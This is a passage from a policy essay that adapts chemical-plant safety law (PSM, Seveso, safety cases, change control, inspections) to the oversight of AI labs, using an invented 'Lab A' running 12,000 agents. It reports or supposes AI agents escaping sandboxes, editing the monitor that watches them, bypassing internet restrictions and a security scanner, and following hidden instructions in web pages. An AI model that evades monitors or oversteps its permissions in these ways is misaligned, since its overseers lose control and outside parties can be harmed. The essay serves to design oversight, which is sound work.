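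Lab A could try to measure the shared failures by staging escapes. In 1,000 staged attempts, two independent safeguards would both fail about ten times, while two safeguards with a fifth of their failures in common would both fail about 26 times. That difference is large enough to detect, but the result would apply only to the kinds of escape the testers thought of, and only if the agents behaved in the test as they would in a real escape.

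Using different kinds of safeguards would be easier than proving that two similar ones are independent. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines, with network barriers around the whole cluster. These barriers can still have faults, as the September incident showed, but they don't rely on one AI model to judge what another is doing.

### Missing records and one-sided evidence

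Lab A's figures are invented. A chemical operator can look up how often a type of valve has failed across thousands of plants over decades, but AI developers have no comparable records. Even a record from last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it grows.

This estimate is too uncertain to rely on. If each safeguard's chance of failing could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, with a fifth of failures shared between safeguards, the same formula gives anything from 0.02 to 1.2 accidents a year. An operator who chose the low end could claim one accident in 50 years, even though the high end implies about one a year.

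This should make a regulator reluctant to approve or refuse a model because of a calculated number. The calculation is still useful because it requires Lab A to state how many attempts it has seen, how it tested the monitor and what could disable both safeguards, and an inspector can check these answers. Annex II would also let Lab A describe the conditions for an accident without giving a probability, which is probably more honest for now.

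A more serious criticism is that the operator writes the report to reach a particular conclusion. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed it over, the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified.

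Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generalised the point in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. She argued that people trying to show a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to the rest, whereas in hazard analysis engineers look for ways the system could become unsafe. An AI developer has strong commercial reasons to want a favourable answer, and long experience without disaster could encourage the same assumption the Nimrod team made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised the related objection that writing safety cases is bad for a developer's own thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

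### Replies, and the example of Piper Alpha

Defenders usually answer that these are faults in how people write safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended making the documents shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* similarly replies to Greenblatt that a properly made safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that the confirmatory exercise he objects to is what engineers already call "paper safety".

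Some AI researchers want reviewers to consider a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes this proposal, noting that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is accurate, but it doesn't refute the proposal. If the danger is that an author looks only for evidence of safety, having a different team look for evidence of danger addresses it directly. At Lab A, such a team might have discovered that the agents could edit the monitor.

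The defenders' best example is the British offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found such inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case for each installation, drawing on the safety reports that Britain already required from hazardous sites on land. Regulations made in 1992 put the recommendation into law, and an offshore operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

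No accident in British waters since Piper Alpha has come close to its death toll. The safety case can't be the only reason, because a separate and quite prescriptive 1989 rule had already required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines, and the industry changed in many other ways. Still, Piper Alpha shows why an operator's own analysis may be worth having. The connected pipelines made the whole arrangement dangerous in a way that an inspector checking individual pieces of equipment could easily miss.

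The offshore regime also puts more pressure on the author than current AI practice does. An offshore operator that writes a poor safety case can't produce oil. When Anthropic or OpenAI writes a poor one, the company still decides whether to continue, and the people who might object either work for it or read the document under conditions it sets.

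## Controlling changes and daily operation

A safety report is accurate only while the site matches its operator's description. Once the report is written, safety depends on the limits staff keep to, who may alter the equipment, and what staff check before restarting it. The American process safety management (PSM) rule deals mainly with this daily work. Covered employers do not have to register with OSHA, according to the agency's current instructions to its inspectors, which Alaska's workplace safety agency has adopted (AKOSH, 2024). They write their own analyses and procedures, keep the analyses on file and show them to OSHA on request.

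### The fourteen elements

PSM has fourteen elements, set out in paragraphs (c) to (p) of OSHA's rule. Congress also specified fourteen in 1990, but OSHA grouped the duties differently and added some, such as compliance audits. The table's last column is a suggestion for AI labs and has no legal standing.

| Element | What a chemical employer does | Possible counterpart at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
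| Employee participation | Consults workers on hazard analyses and lets them read the results | Researchers and engineers help write the analyses and can read them |
| Process safety information | Records chemical hazards, equipment and safe limits | Records each model's abilities, tools and permissions |
| Process hazard analysis | Works out what could go wrong and how to control it | Does the same for agents and the code they can change |
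| Operating procedures | Writes steps for start-up, normal running and shutdown | Writes steps for starting, supervising and pausing agents |
| Training | Trains operators, and again at least every three years | Trains the people who direct agents |
| Contractors | Checks their safety record and warns them of hazards | Does the same for rating firms, testers and suppliers of outside agents |
| Pre-startup safety review | Checks new or altered plant before chemicals enter it | Checks new tools and access before agents use them |
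| Mechanical integrity | Inspects and tests tanks, valves and alarms | Tests sandboxes, monitors and pause switches |
| Hot work permit | Issues a dated permit for welding near a process | Issues an expiring permit to run a model without its usual safeguards |
| Management of change | Reviews changes before making them | Reviews new model versions, tools and permissions |
| Incident investigation | Investigates accidents and near misses | Investigates escapes and serious blocked attempts |
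| Emergency planning | Plans for the whole plant | Plans how to isolate systems and stop agents |
| Compliance audits | Audits itself at least every three years | Audits itself more often, because models change faster |
| Trade secrets | Gives safety staff the information they need, even if it is secret | Gives reviewers confidential model details under a secrecy agreement |

An employer with a covered process must comply with all fourteen requirements, even if it can show that a release is unlikely, because coverage depends on the quantity of the chemical.

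When OSHA was writing the rule, the White House budget office suggested letting each company use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other duties it needed. OSHA replied that Congress had not given it that choice, and that witnesses at its hearings thought the duties were too closely connected to separate. An industry consulting group reported that most accidents involved a breakdown in at least one of them. AI developers largely have the freedom that the budget office proposed. A lab can adopt strong monitoring without a formal procedure for changes, even though a change could disable the monitoring.

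### Why the rule prescribes procedures

PSM lets employers choose their own methods and equipment, including which valves to buy. OSHA took this approach because it worried that specific requirements would freeze technology, and because the same standard had to cover both refineries and warehouses. Many companies supported the choice, including Ashland Petroleum, although some of its own reviewers had wanted specific requirements.

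An employer has to follow the method it chooses, so this approach is less lenient than it may look. PSM, for example, requires employers to control who enters a process area but does not specify how. The instructions AKOSH adopted describe a plant where maintenance staff tell the lead operator why they are coming in and sign a log in the control room. OSHA accepts that system and expects the plant to use it.

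The rule also regulates equipment indirectly, by requiring employers to document that theirs complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In chemicals, this means codes from bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. AI has few such codes, but the guidance attached to PSM offers a partial solution. When a new technology departs from existing codes, the employer documents why its design suits the purpose. Most of an AI lab's safeguards would fall into this category.

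### Process hazard analysis

In its booklet for employers, OSHA calls process hazard analysis the key provision of PSM. Before the analysis, the employer compiles written information about the process, including the largest quantity of the chemical it intends to hold, the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them.

A team then looks for ways the process could fail. The rule accepts several methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped, reversed or became too strong. In a fault tree analysis, the team starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it. The team must include someone with experience of the specific process and someone who knows the method. It has to consider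 earlier incidents, human error and what happens when the controls fail.

The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and record how. OSHA recommends that an employer reject one only in writing and on evidence of one of four things:

- the analysis contains a significant factual error
- the measure is unnecessary for protecting the employer's own workers or its contractors
- another measure would give enough protection
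- the measure is infeasible

A law for AI labs would have to widen the list's second ground, because PSM protects workers and most of the damage from Lab A's agents could be to people outside the company.

A team must update the analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. According to the guidance, checklists work well for a stable process but may miss the latest changes. This makes them a poor main method for an AI lab.

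### Management of change

In the spring of 1974, engineers at Flixborough removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe without properly studying its design. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. Management of change is meant to prevent this kind of accident.

PSM requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. Workers whose jobs the change affects must be trained in it before the process restarts.

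The only exception is a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn steel valve for an identical one qualifies. A brass valve may fit the same pipe but still need a review, because the liquid might corrode it. If the specification does not mention the metal, however, brass satisfies it and the swap needs no review.

An AI lab could easily write a specification that is too loose. If Lab A specifies that its agents run on "the current coding model", every new model is a replacement in kind, even one that is twice as capable. A useful specification would name the model version, list its tools and permissions, and give the range of test results for which the hazard analysis holds. PSM already applies this kind of control to software, since the guidance counts computer program revisions as changes, along with experiments and altered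 alarms.

Engineers at software companies already review each other's code before accepting it, mostly to check whether it works. Management of change also requires checking how the new code affects the safety of everything connected to it.

### Pre-startup review and contractors

The pre-startup safety review applies to new facilities, and to existing ones after a modification that changes the written safety information. Before dangerous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place, and that operators have finished their training. A new facility must also have resolved the recommendations of its hazard analysis, and a modified one must have gone through management of change. The review covers the equipment as built, whereas the people who approve a change assess a proposal.

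OSHA gave contractors special attention because one had been working near the release at the Phillips plant in 1989. It commissioned a study of contract labour in the petrochemical industry and reopened its rulemaking for comments on the study. The final rule requires the host company to consider a contractor's safety record before hiring it, explain the relevant hazards, control access to the process and check the contractor's performance periodically. The contractor must train its own workers and tell the host about hazards they find. Caterers and cleaners are exempt. Under the instructions adopted by AKOSH, coverage depends on the work rather than the job title, and the host is also responsible for subcontractors.

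AI labs use many outside workers. The conversations that bypassed Anthropic's biological filters were with contractors it had hired to rate its models, so a duty to check contractor controls separately might have exposed the lapse sooner. The duty could also cover agents. If Lab A used another company's AI agent to edit its code, the agent would be doing specialist work on a covered process. If that agent then used agents from a third company, Lab A would be responsible for those too.

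### Lab A connects its agents to the internet

Suppose researchers at Lab A want to give its 12,000 agents internet access so the agents can read software documentation and new papers. The agents currently work in a sandbox with no outside connection. This example is invented.

An engineer could make the change in a minute by editing one network rule. Under a PSM-style procedure, Lab A would first ask whether the change was a replacement in kind. It would not be, because the agents have no outside connection under the specification.

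The researchers then fill in a change form. Under "technical basis" they have to explain why the agents need the internet, and their answer may show that a smaller change is enough. If the agents need only documentation, Lab A could keep a copy inside the sandbox and update it every night. Suppose the researchers show that some tasks need live pages, and ask for read-only access to a list of approved sites for 30 days. The form must also describe the effect on safety, the new operating instructions and how the connection will be removed after 30 days.

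PSM lets the employer choose the signatories. For a significant change, the guidance suggests that the operations, maintenance and safety departments approve it. At Lab A the approvers might be the head of the research platform, the network security team and a safety team that does not report to the researchers making the request. An AI system could help draft the form, but people should sign it. Otherwise an agent that can alter the approval software could grant itself a permission.

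Next, the team redoes the hazard analysis for any scenario that relied on the sandbox. The scenario of an agent leaving its permitted environment had two safeguards, and if the new connection made the sandbox useless, the earlier estimate of one accident every four years would rise to about one a year. A HAZOP of the connection would add questions such as these:

- **More:** could the agents send so many requests that they overload someone's website?
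- **Reverse:** could code or passwords leave through a connection meant for reading? Even a request for a web page can carry data out in the address.
- **Other than:** could a page contain hidden instructions that an agent follows?
- **None:** what if the monitor stops receiving records while the agents continue browsing?

The answers lead to recommendations. Lab A might route all requests through one server that blocks unusual addresses, and build an interlock, a device that stops a process automatically, to close the connection whenever the monitor fails. On-call staff would learn to use the interlock.

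The pre-startup review tests all this before any agent goes online. Engineers try to reach forbidden sites from every group of machines, because one faulty network setting can let a model out, as OpenAI found in September 2026. They also try to send out a dummy file, switch off the monitor to see whether the connection closes, and time how long it takes to disconnect every agent.

Lab A could then connect 100 agents for a week before connecting the rest. PSM does not require this, but chemical engineers similarly build a pilot plant, a small version of a production line, before the full one. A reaction that is safe in a small vessel can overheat in a large one. Doubling all of a vessel's dimensions gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so each litre has half as much surface to lose heat through. Agents may also behave differently in large numbers. Among 100 agents,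 4,950 possible pairs could exchange information, and among 12,000 there are about 72 million. A week without problems among 100 agents would be useful evidence about faulty settings but weak evidence about how the full group would behave.

### Ten small changes

Lab A might have more trouble with a series of changes that each look too small to matter than with an obviously significant change such as internet access.

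Suppose its agents complete 50% of a set of test tasks, and Lab A treats a change as "material" only if it raises that rate by at least 10%. Over two months the company improves the agents' instructions, lengthens their memory and retrains the model on its own code. It makes ten changes in all, and each raises the success rate by 3% of its previous value. The total gain is

1.03^10 − 1 ≈ 0.34

or 34%. The agents now complete about 67% of the tasks, but no single change came near the 10% line.

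| Changes made | Success rate | Gain from the latest change | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 54.6% | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 3% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 63.3% | 3% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 3% | 34.4% |

Testing each change separately would not help much, because the gains are too small to measure. If Lab A used 500 tasks, two test runs would typically differ by about three percentage points by chance alone. The first change adds only 1.5 points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance, while all ten together add 17, which would be easy to detect.

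Current AI law leaves this problem mostly to the developer. If the EU Code of Practice covered Lab A's model, the internet connection would probably trigger an event-based update, because it gives the agents a new tool. Ten modest improvements might not, because the provider judges whether each one is material, as Kwon and Casper note.

The state laws in California and New York also let developers set their own criteria. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish material modifications within 30 days, but those deadlines apply to the framework, not the model. A developer could adopt the 10% line, compare each version only with the one before it, and still comply with both laws. It might not mention the improvement in its quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

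PSM handles small changes better because it has no materiality threshold. Every change except a replacement in kind goes through the procedure, and the size of the change affects only the depth of the review. But a reviewer who looked at Lab A's changes one at a time could reasonably approve all ten. The five-year update of the hazard analysis would show their combined effect, but much too late for an AI model.

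A cumulative limit would be a simple addition. Lab A would compare each proposed version with the last one that went through a full hazard analysis, instead of with the previous day's version. Three changes would bring the gain to 9.3% and a fourth to 12.6%, so Lab A would have to do a full analysis before making the fourth. The count would then restart, and the eighth change would require another analysis. Ten changes would lead to two full analyses, compared with none under the developer's own rule.

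The limit would also need rules for variants. Kwon and Casper point out that one assessed system can become many variants, each developing separately. Only a full analysis should restart the count of accumulated gain, so each variant should inherit its parent's total. Otherwise, Lab A could restart the count by making a copy.

Success rates also become misleading near the top of the scale. An improvement from 90% to 98% is a gain of less than 9%, so it would stay below the limit. But an agent that has to get ten independent steps right would finish the job 82% of the time instead of 35%. A drafter could set a second limit on the fall in the failure rate, which is 80% in this example.

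Developers might still choose tests that their models improve on slowly. Kwon and Casper raise a similar worry about any rule that depends on capability tests. Developers would gain less from choosing such tests if the rules also set limits on things an inspector can count. For example, Lab A might need a full analysis if the number of agents rose by a quarter, if agents gained write access to a new system, or if 90 days had passed since the last analysis. These figures are again invented, and a regulator would have to adjust them with experience. The state laws don't prevent a careful developer from adopting such limits in its own framework now.

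### When research changes every day

OSHA did not apply PSM to chemistry research labs, which helps answer the objection that a rule designed for chemical plants would bring a research lab to a halt because its methods change constantly. In a letter to the American Chemical Society, OSHA (1992) explained that a laboratory uses relatively small quantities of chemicals, below the PSM thresholds, and does not use them to make a product. Other facilities on the same site remain covered if they hold a threshold quantity.

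That exemption is narrow. According to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, OSHA's definition of laboratory use excludes procedures that are part of a production process or that "in any way simulate" one. A pilot plant simulates production by design, so PSM should apply if the plant holds a threshold quantity, even if the work is experimental. Like RMP's laboratory exemption, this one would be little help to Lab A, whose 12,000 agents do its everyday research.

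PSM lets operators of a covered process adjust conditions freely within established limits, and requires a review only before they go outside them. Plants that make varied batches can also use one hazard analysis for a representative batch, if the recipes differ only slightly and the employer has documented the chemistry across the full range. Lab A could similarly analyse a family of experiments once, such as training runs below a certain size with no outside connection, and let researchers vary them as they liked.

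The depth of review can also vary. The guidance suggests that an authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a full hazard evaluation. Suppose Lab A makes 200 changes a day, of which 190 are within approved limits, nine need a checklist and one needs a full analysis. If a checklist takes 20 minutes and a full analysis takes 40 hours, the reviews take 43 hours of staff time a day, or the work of five or six people. A company running 12,000 agents could provide those staff.

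The calculation depends on sorting the changes correctly. If Lab A misclassified 1% of the 190, about two changes a day would go ahead without the review they needed. The analogy with batch chemistry is also weakest here. A chemist can test the recipes at both ends of a range and be fairly confident about those in between, but AI developers can't always predict how a modified model will behave. Lab A would have to set narrow limits at first and check a random sample of the changes it had let through.

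Temporary changes need particular care because successful experiments tend to become permanent. According to the guidance, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. The guidance recommends a time limit for each change and a check that staff have restored the original conditions. AI labs have an advantage over chemical plants here because software can withdraw a permission automatically on a set date.

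### Slower safety work and more paperwork

A change procedure can delay safety improvements as well as dangerous experiments. If Lab A finds a hole in its monitor, the repair shouldn't have to wait a week for three signatures. But safety work should not be exempt from the procedure, because a faulty repair could switch the monitor off.

PSM's maintenance rules require an employer to correct equipment that is outside its acceptable limits before using it again, or to correct it in a safe and timely way while taking whatever measures are necessary to keep operation safe. Lab A could apply this by pausing the affected agents, or withdrawing their more dangerous permissions, until it had reviewed and installed the repair. It should not need a change form to stop the agents, since PSM already requires written emergency shutdown procedures that name the conditions for shutdown and assign responsibility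 to qualified operators. Pausing agents could still interrupt safety research.

OSHA expected PSM to cost employers $863.5 million a year for the first five years and $390.1 million a year for the next five, before counting any savings. The budget office worried that small employers would bear high costs for little benefit. OSHA kept small employers in the rule because the danger depends on the amount of the chemical present, not the size of the company, but it published simpler guidance for them.

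A stronger objection is that paperwork may replace judgement. PSM covered BP's Texas City refinery when an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. A reviewer who signs dozens of forms a week may stop reading them, and a lab could use its own AI models to generate polished forms with little effort. A long, well-written hazard analysis would then be weaker evidence that anyone had thought about the hazard.

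The guidance tells auditors to interview staff and watch them work as well as read the documents. If a mechanic changes a valve without filling in a form, the change is found only if someone notices it. An AI lab's computer systems normally record each new permission that an engineer gives an agent, so its auditors could also compare every permission in force with the approved forms and list the ones that nobody had reviewed. This would find missing forms but not carelessly completed ones, and it would work only if the agents could not edit the records.

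## Inspecting the site and stopping unsafe work

Lab A's auditors could compare every permission with the approved forms, but they would report their findings to Lab A. Under chemical law, public inspectors also visit sites, whether or not the operator agrees, and authorities can close a dangerous site. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have both powers over an AI lab's internal work, although outsiders have started working inside two of the labs by agreement.

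### How often inspectors visit

Article 20 of Seveso III requires governments to inspect upper-tier sites every 12 months and lower-tier sites every 36 months. An authority may set other intervals in an inspection programme if it has systematically appraised each site's hazards, considering the harm an accident could do and the operator's record of compliance. The European Commission notes that such a programme must be at least as effective as the fixed intervals.

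Inspectors examine the operator's organisation and management as well as its equipment, so a visit may cover training records as well as valves. The authority must send the operator its conclusions and a list of necessary actions within four months. If it found an important breach, it must inspect again within six months. It must also make extra visits as soon as possible after serious complaints, accidents and near misses.

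Between 2019 and 2022, governments inspected an average of 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous four years. The rest came under risk-based programmes, so they were not necessarily neglected. The share of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65% to 86%. Several governments blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for less frequent visits. The governments reported all these figures themselves, and some counted the same site under both kinds of programme, so the figures are only a rough guide.

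The American PSM rule sets no interval for OSHA inspections. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the CSB found that OSHA had made only nine full planned PSM inspections in the previous ten years, none of them at a refinery. OSHA had last inspected the fertiliser company at West, Texas, in 1985, 28 years before the explosion there. Employers must audit themselves every three years, but a poor audit may go unnoticed for a long time.

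In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive charges operators for the hours its staff spend on COMAH work, such as visiting the site and assessing the safety report, but operators do not choose their inspectors.

Annual visits would be too slow for an AI lab. A fault that appears at a random moment between two annual inspections goes undetected for six months on average, and a lab's use of AI can change greatly in that time, as Anthropic's did in 2026. An inspector could visit more often and check samples of the lab's records. Suppose an inspector goes to Lab A every month and picks 300 changes at random from those that the company treated as too minor to review. If 1% of them needed a review, the chance of finding at least one is

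1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The result is much the same whether Lab A made 5,000 such changes or 50,000, so a small team could do the work. But if only one change in 10,000 needed a review, the chance of finding one would fall to about 3%. For rare and dangerous faults, the inspector would do better to test the safeguards directly, for example by having Lab A stage an escape.

### The power to close a site

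Article 19 requires governments to prohibit the use of a site, or any part of it, if the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". One sign of this is a serious failure to carry out the actions in an inspection report. Governments may also close a site whose operator has not submitted its notification or safety report on time. The operator can appeal.

Nine countries reported closures between 2019 and 2022, affecting 67 sites, or 0.6% of the total. The number may be low because few sites are seriously deficient, or because officials hesitate to stop a working plant. It also leaves out operators who made repairs because an inspector threatened closure.

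A British inspector who sees a risk of serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice immediately, and the notice normally stays in force during an appeal. OSHA has no such power, so if an employer refuses to remove an imminent danger, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order.

The power to close part of a site would be especially useful at an AI lab. Suppose inspectors found that Lab A's agents could edit the software that monitors them, and that Lab A had known since the last visit. The authority could withdraw the agents' write access until Lab A had moved the monitor out of their reach. Meanwhile, researchers could continue their work and the agents could still read code. Enforcing the order would be harder than sealing a valve because an engineer could restore the permission in a minute, so the authority would need a live record of permissions that Lab A could not alter.

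### Who can inspect an AI lab now

The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU AI Act's rules for these models do not require routine visits, and the toughest measures (restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it) concern the market, so they would not affect a model that a lab had never released. The office's power over internal use also depends on the disputed reading of Recital 97.

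American states rely on auditors. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, which requires audits from 2028. California's registry lists auditors but does not require labs to admit them. A Californian bill, SB 813, would go further by having a state commission license private verifiers. Developers that passed the verifiers' checks would gain some protection from liability, but participation would be voluntary. The bill was pending when Thomas (2026) described it in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

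In June 2026, OpenAI proposed annual audits in a blueprint for federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that these audits would check whether a lab followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete. The audits would therefore be only as strict as the lab's framework. The blueprint would also require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment. Neither proposal's evaluation would stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally.

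The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers training. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, including internal controls on models during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, and outside scrutiny. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could be hired a month before there are standards to audit against. A committee of each company's board will "aim" to review compliance by the same January date. The accord has no penalty for missing these dates, though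 a company that did so would face embarrassment.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because a misaligned model might cause harm inside the company long before release, and because the danger depends as much on the lab's monitors and procedures as on the model. Hazardous-site regulation covers the site as well as the chemical for the same reason, since testing a sample of chlorine does not reveal the condition of the tank.

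Anthropic admitted six METR employees in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, needs approval to publish.

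OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are more restrictive. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's AI monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the two organisations published only a broad summary of a 61-page report. The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A Seveso authority would have had to make sure the operator acted on its findings.

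In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, including during internal deployment. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic. Apollo's evaluators may publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

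METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. OSHA inspectors have had a legal right to such interviews since the agency began, and British inspectors can require people to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true.

| Who inspects | Basis | Access | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso authority (for comparison) | EU directive and national law | By right | Must close seriously deficient sites |
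| European AI Office | EU AI Act | By right, for covered models | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | State law | For the audit | None |
| External auditors under the accord | Voluntary pledge | What the company grants | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Close to an employee's, with exceptions | None |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreement with the company | Set separately for each assessment | None |

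*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, mainly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The paper is right about authority, but publication can also be a check, and a company that expelled its evaluators would have to explain why.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have voluntarily stopped work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its models breached outside organisations during tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September,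 OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions.

These decisions compare well with chemical practice in some respects. Each company acted within weeks and gave up expensive computing time without being ordered to. A public authority would first have had to learn of the problem and then establish that the safeguards were seriously deficient.

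| Stoppage | Who decided | On what evidence | Who permits the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure under Article 19 | Public authority | Inspection findings and the operator's documents | The authority, or an appeal body |
| OpenAI, August and September | OpenAI | Mainly its own investigations | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | Mainly its own review | Anthropic |

The restart is the weakest point in the companies' procedures. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It had made a similar decision in the summer about a model that had deliberately bypassed a security scanner. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI redesigned its monitoring, wrote new tests based on real failures and changed the model's training.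 These may have been the right fixes, but OpenAI, which wanted the model back, also designed the tests and judged the results.

Competition adds to the pressure to restart. Thomas notes that Anthropic had already dropped an earlier safety guarantee on the grounds that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A legal prohibition under Article 19 does not remove this pressure, because it closes one site while competitors stay open, but it does take the decision to restart away from the company.

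Government control has its own problems. In June 2026 the American government revoked public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, over security fears. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argues that even the administration did not know what standard a company would have to meet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, adds that Anthropic disputed the danger and that the government had disclosed almost none of its evidence. Article 19 also uses a vague phrase, but a chemical operator receives written findings and can appeal.

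A drafter could let Lab A pause its agents whenever it liked. It would be better to tie official review to the cause of a pause than to review every pause, which might make Lab A hesitate to pause at all. Lab A would need the authority's agreement to restart agents affected by a serious escape, but not to restart agents after a precautionary pause.

### Bank examiners as an alternative

The closest alternative to the chemical model is bank supervision. Examiners read a bank's confidential records throughout the year, and at the largest banks some work on the premises. They can press for changes before the bank has broken a specific rule. A 2026 opinion article proposed the same system for frontier AI labs. A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026) quotes it at length and objects to creating another body of government experts. Amodei also cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded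 evaluators.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as powers to gather information, combined with wide discretion in using them. It would reserve supervision for cases where no other form of regulation could achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills suggests in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision may be the best way to manage the risks of frontier AI while allowing innovation.

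Discretion suits AI because the standards are unsettled. An examiner who sees that a lab's monitoring isn't keeping up with its agents could demand improvements without waiting for a rule about monitoring. But outsiders can't easily tell whether examiners are doing their job. Tarullo (2026) wrote *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* in response to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and two other large American banks in spring 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Its examiners saw many of the problems but didn't make the bank fix them in time, so a lab regulator would need firm deadlines as well as good access.

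Koonin sees merit in continuous engagement, confidential disclosure and the power to require repairs before a crisis. But he doubts that supervisors would have as much power over labs as over banks, because a lab could move abroad, and domestic supervisors cannot regulate developers in other countries.

Site rules can't reach foreign developers, but a lab's threat to relocate is less convincing because its researchers and data centres are much harder to move than its model files. Chemical operators, like AI labs, don't depend on their regulator for deposit insurance as banks do, but authorities still have leverage over them because they can close the plant.

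A variant would let the industry write its own rules under government control. Thomas bases his version on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers must join and which can suspend or expel them. A public agency would approve the rules for AI, and the industry body could suspend a model. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that Google and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had backed versions of the idea. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas an AI body might have about a dozen. Thomas expects this to make the members easier to watch, but it would also give each of them far more influence over the rules.

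### Finding inspectors and keeping them independent

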